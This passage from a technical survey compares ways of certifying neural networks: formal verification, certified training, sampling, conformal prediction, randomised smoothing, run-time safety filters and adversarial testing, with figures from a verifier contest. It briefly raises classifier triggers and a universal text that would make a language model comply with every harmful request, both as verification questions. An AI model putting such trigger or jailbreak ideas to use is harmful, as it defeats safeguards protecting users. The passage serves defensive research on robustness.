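Both properties are universal. For an alternating property, the company could seal a policy together with the model and prove in zero knowledge that the policy works for every state. The zero-knowledge checks of witness functions described earlier cover only true-or-false formulas, so a system for neural policies would have to combine the two techniques. The user would also need evidence that the deployed service runs the sealed weights, because the proof applies only to those weights.

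## How do these methods compare with other ways of certifying a network?

In the lane example, a verifier can prove that the steering policy leads into the goal from every offset in [−1, 1]. Other methods give weaker guarantees, but some of them work on networks far too large for a verifier. Random sampling can show that at most one offset in a thousand misses the goal, with a small risk that this claim is false. A filter that checks each action before the vehicle carries it out guarantees only the actions it has approved. If an attack finds no failure, there may still be failures that it missed.

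### Universal verification

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track instances in this year's contest between verifiers, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, so writing a competitive verifier no longer has to take years.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of these properties let only one pixel vary. It also settled 20 of 21 questions about image generators that have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Transformers are much harder to verify because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each,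 α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, with a limit of 100 seconds per property.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances. However, the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so these instances are a poor test of whether a verifier's proofs are sound. On other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

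Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, computed bounds for a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its more than one billion weights took up about 4 GB, and the whole computation needed 26.8 GB. They measured memory use on this network, but not whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything useful. Splitting the computation between two graphics processors halved the memory on each but made the bounds much looser on deeper networks. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

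Faster verifiers also help with alternating properties, because many methods for checking them call a verifier repeatedly. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, modified the verifier Marabou to store combinations of ReLU signs it has ruled out and reuse them in any later query that narrows an earlier one. This made it up to 1.9 times faster across three tasks, including the search for minimal sufficient sets of features. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, tightened Marabou's bounds by considering small groups of neurons together, which let it solve 49% more queries about digit classifiers.

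### Certified training

Certified training can make neural policies easier to verify, and it also works for image classifiers. For classifiers, it lowers a guaranteed upper limit on the training loss over all allowed changes to an image. Training alone proves nothing about the finished network, so a verifier still has to check each image. Researchers then report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

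Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained this way for a new benchmark of hard instances. On small colour photographs in ten categories, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, one network had an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network with the same architecture had 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly, so getting the guarantee means losing a lot of accuracy.

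Some images lack certificates because of limits in the verifier rather than in the network. A wider version of the first network had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on another 14.3% of the images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The wider network could therefore be robust on anything from 60.3% to 74.6% of the images. The range for the narrower network is 66.0% to 72.6%, so the wider one may be more robust, although nobody can currently prove it.

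### Sampling

Suppose we draw n states independently and run the policy on each. If the policy's failure probability is more than ε, the chance that it passes on all n states is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 13,809, this chance is below one in a million. So if 13,809 samples contain no failure, we can say with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that the failure probability is at most 0.001.

The main advantage of sampling is that the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or on how many variables describe the state. Its main assumption is that the samples come from the same distribution as the states that will occur when the policy is used.

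Smaller samples can be misleading. In the lane example with a goal of 0.4, offsets above 14/15 have no safe correction. They fill 1/30 of the range, and 100 uniform samples miss them all with probability (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or about 3.4%. When that happens, the 95% confidence bound is that at most 2.95% of offsets fail, which is false because 3.33% do. Raising the confidence to 1 − 10⁻⁶ increases the bound to 12.9%, which is correct but too loose to be very reassuring.

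A sampling guarantee can be correct even when the network has a dangerous failure. In the obstacle example, the policy clip(999,999x) misses the required distance for only one offset in a million, so it passes 13,800 random tests about 98.6% of the time. It satisfies the claim that it fails on at most one offset in a thousand, but it violates the universal property.

Engineers often use the samples to choose a decision as well as to test it, and then the simple bound no longer applies. Scenario optimisation corrects for this. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, describe the standard result. Suppose that each sample puts a convex constraint on d decision variables and that we choose the best decision satisfying all m constraints. The probability that this decision violates the constraint for more than a share ε of new cases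 is then at most

(1 − ε)ᵐ + mε(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻¹ + …,

with d terms, each of them a binomial probability. With one decision variable, this is the simple bound again. With two, the same guarantee as before requires about 16,700 samples.

Conformal prediction turns measurements into a range that will probably contain the next one. Suppose an engineer records the distance from the middle after each of 999 steering corrections on a real vehicle. If the next distance comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 99% chance that it will be no larger than the 990th smallest of those recorded. The method needs no model of the vehicle.

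But the 99% is an average over all the sets of measurements the engineer might have collected. For one particular set of 999, the chance that the limit covers at least 99% of future cases is only about 54%. Using the largest measurement as the limit raises this chance to more than 99.99%.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal methods to networks that label every pixel of street scenes and medical images. Deterministic verifiers cannot handle such networks at this scale. The method computes one set that contains the network's whole output with high probability. A separate guarantee for each pixel would be useless, because a 0.1% risk for each of 1,000 pixels can add up to 100%. The probability is over image changes drawn at random from a chosen distribution, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who picks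 the worst change.

### What nesting does to sampling

For a property of the form ∀x ∃u, each sampled state x needs its own search for a suitable action. Checking an action against the model can prove that it works, but a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable action exists. For example, with the goal of 0.4, the only safe corrections for the offset 0.93 are between −1 and −0.995. A search that tries 100 random corrections misses this interval about 78% of the time.

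The result can still be a valid guarantee, because the search is in effect a policy and sampling tests that policy. If the search finds a safe action for each of 13,800 random states, then with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ it fails on at most 0.1% of states. The search always fails on states that have no safe action, so they also make up at most 0.1%.

Sampling cannot prove the inner "for all" in ∃u ∀x. Suppose we want a single correction u that keeps the next offset as small as possible for every starting offset. We draw 16,700 starting offsets and choose the u that minimises γ, the largest distance from the middle after the correction across these samples. The constraints are convex in u and γ, so the scenario result applies. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, the chosen u keeps the vehicle within γ of the middle for at least 99.9% of starting offsets.

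Yet the claim "u keeps the vehicle within γ for every offset" is almost certainly false. With the best single correction, the largest distance is 1.25, at both ends of the range, x = −1 and x = 1. Random samples come close to the ends but almost never include both, so the computed γ is slightly less than 1.25. For a trigger meant to fool a classifier, even the scenario result does not apply, because a neural network's constraints on the trigger are generally not convex. A tester can still choose a trigger using one set of images and measure its success rate on a fresh set.

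### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to prove a universal statement about a smoothed version of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced its standard form in 2019. To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier adds random noise to x many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

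If the most common label has probability p, greater than ½, then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within Euclidean distance

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reason is that moving the centre of the noise by a distance r can only shift a limited amount of probability. In the worst case, the label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above ½ as long as r is less than R.

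Sampling gives a lower bound on the unknown probability p. If 13,800 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.999 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. With σ = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, this gives a radius R ≈ 0.77. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values, the guarantee covers every change of up to about 3.5/255 per value. For an image with 150,528 values, the same radius covers every change of up to only about 0.5/255 per value. Doubling R without changing σ would take roughly 43 billion noisy copies. Increasing σ instead makes the images harder to recognise.

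The method uses only the network's outputs, so the network can have any size and structure. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system must also run the network many times for each image. As with an ordinary robustness proof, certifying one image also rules out any trigger within the same radius that forces all images to a label different from that image's.

Smoothing can also repair conformal guarantees, which no longer hold when someone attacks the inputs (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, 2025). *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses smoothing to extend these guarantees to all input changes within a given radius. It describes verifiers as an efficient alternative, but only for simpler models and small radii. Massena and colleagues instead use networks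 whose output cannot change by more than their input does, so they can bound the effect of an attack directly. Their method works at the scale of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### Safety filters at run time

A safety filter checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any action that fails the check. Because the current state is given, the filter only has to determine whether a safe action exists there, a question with a single quantifier. It never has to check states that the system doesn't visit.

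With a goal of 0.4, the policy u = −x would leave an offset of 0.425 from x = 0.85. The filter finds that corrections between −1 and −0.875 satisfy |1.275 + u| ≤ 0.4. It applies −0.875, the one closest to the policy's output, which leaves the vehicle exactly 0.4 from the middle. Every offset up to 0.4 also has a safe correction, so the filter can keep the vehicle within the goal from then on. It can do the same from any starting offset up to 14/15, even though the alternating property is false over the range as a whole.

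At x = 0.97, the best correction leaves an offset of 0.455, so no safe action exists. The filter detects this only when the vehicle reaches that state. It can still apply u = −1 as the least harmful choice, but it can no longer guarantee safety. In the lane example, the vehicle recovers one step later, but a car with worn brakes may not recover. From the state p = 0.5 and v = 1 in the earlier example, the car cannot avoid the wall, yet a filter that checks only 0.1 time units ahead will keep finding actions that pass its check until the crash is close. A filter that enforces a verified barrier function avoids this problem, but verifying the function requires proving a ∀∃ property in advance.

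The filter also depends on its model of the system. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) notes that safety filters can use margins computed from data. For example, an engineer could estimate the model's error by conformal prediction and subtract it from the goal. But a 99% guarantee for each step is weak over a long journey, because the 1% risks from 100 steps can add up to 100%. The filter's corrections also change which states the vehicle visits, so the earlier measurements may no longer be representative.

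### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testing searches for failures directly. A typical attack computes how the output changes with each input value, takes a small step in the direction that most reduces the correct label's lead, and repeats while staying within the allowed range. Such attacks are much better than random sampling at finding rare failures.

The contest shows how much such an attack can miss. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs one standard attack and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,182. On a benchmark of 60 instances, some with counterexamples hidden from standard attacks, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45. (The organisers marked α,β-CROWN's answer to one more as incorrect, which is a good reason to want proofs that an independent program can check.)

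Attacks and formal verification work well together. *Veriphi* (2026) describes a tool that attacks the network first, for ten seconds by default, and calls the verifier α,β-CROWN only if the attack fails. This avoids a slow search for a proof when a counterexample is easy to find.

Attacks are less conclusive when quantifiers are nested. For ∀x ∃u, an attack can look for states where the best action found does badly, but a better action may exist. An attack can also find a trigger that works on every image in a test set, but this doesn't show that the trigger works on all images. An ordinary attack can still refute the claim that one particular policy or trigger always works.

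### How far this is from language models

Kimi K2, an open language model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as the largest classifier in the verifiers' contest and 13 million times as many as the largest vision transformer there. Speedups of 1.9 times are small compared with that difference in size. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that SMT solvers and abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes bound propagation, so far work only for small networks, but it expects that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible.

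Sampling already works on language models. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The model's answers are random, so each run draws an independent sample from the same distribution that defines this probability. In one example, they saw no harmful answers with the model's randomness set to 0.7 and four with it set to 1.0.

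When harmful answers are very rare, ordinary sampling gives an upper limit on their probability but no useful lower limit. Nazeri and colleagues therefore steer the search towards harmful answers and add up the probabilities that the original model assigns to the ones they find. This sum is a lower limit on the true probability, however unreliable the steering is. Both limits apply only to the prompt tested and depend on the program or person that decides which answers are harmful.

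Many safety questions about language models involve all prompts. One with alternating quantifiers is whether some fixed text makes a model comply with every harmful request it is attached to. No one seems to have certified that such a text doesn't exist for a deployed language model. Jiang and Haghtalab did prove an alternating property at this scale, that GPT-style transformers are surjective, but they reasoned mathematically about the architecture rather than computing on a trained model's weights. The alternating properties that people have verified for controllers involve much smaller networks, such as barrier functions with two layers of 64 neurons.

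### Choosing a method

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Scale so far | Cost | If the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating verification | Every state has a safe action, for example | Accurate model, known ranges | Barrier networks with tens of neurons per layer | Seconds to hours, with exponential growth | The property is open unless there is refuting evidence |
| Universal verification | Every input in a region gets an acceptable output | Known region, harmless rounding | 138 million parameters for some image changes | Seconds to hours per query | A counterexample refutes the property, but a timeout leaves it open |
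| Certified training, then verification | The same, for each certified image | The same | Classifiers for small photographs | Lower accuracy and more training | The image may still be robust |
| Randomised smoothing | Changes within a radius keep the label, with high confidence | The system uses the smoothed classifier | Any network that can run many times | Often thousands of runs per image | The image has no certificate |
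| Sampling and scenario methods | At most a share ε of cases fail, with high confidence | Independent, representative samples | Any size | About 13,800 runs for ε = 0.001 | One failure refutes a universal property, and the failure rate can still be estimated |
| Conformal prediction | The next result lies in a range, with a chosen probability | New cases resemble the old ones | Large image-labelling networks | Hundreds or thousands of measurements | The range is too wide to be useful |
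| Run-time filter | Each approved action meets the condition | Accurate model, fast enough check | One state at a time | A search at each step | The system needs an emergency action |
| Adversarial testing | None if it finds nothing | Usually access to gradients | Any size | Often seconds | Failures may remain |

Alternating verification is most useful before a controller exists, when engineers need to know whether safe control is possible or which states to avoid. Once they have a policy, they can check it with an ordinary verifier, which is easier. If the policy comes from a supplier who keeps changing it, a filter with a verified barrier function may be better, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the policy.

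For a classifier that faces deliberate attacks, universal verification is suitable if the network is small enough, and certified training can make verification easier. Smoothing is the main option for larger networks, if the system can handle the extra runs. In either case, attacks take little enough compute to try first.

Sampling suits systems that face ordinary, unplanned variation and can tolerate an occasional failure. If a car makes ten decisions a second, a limit of 0.001 on the probability of failure per decision would still allow a failure every 100 seconds on average. Certifying a limit of one in a billion would take about 13.8 billion samples without a failure, so proving that no failure exists may be easier for small controllers.
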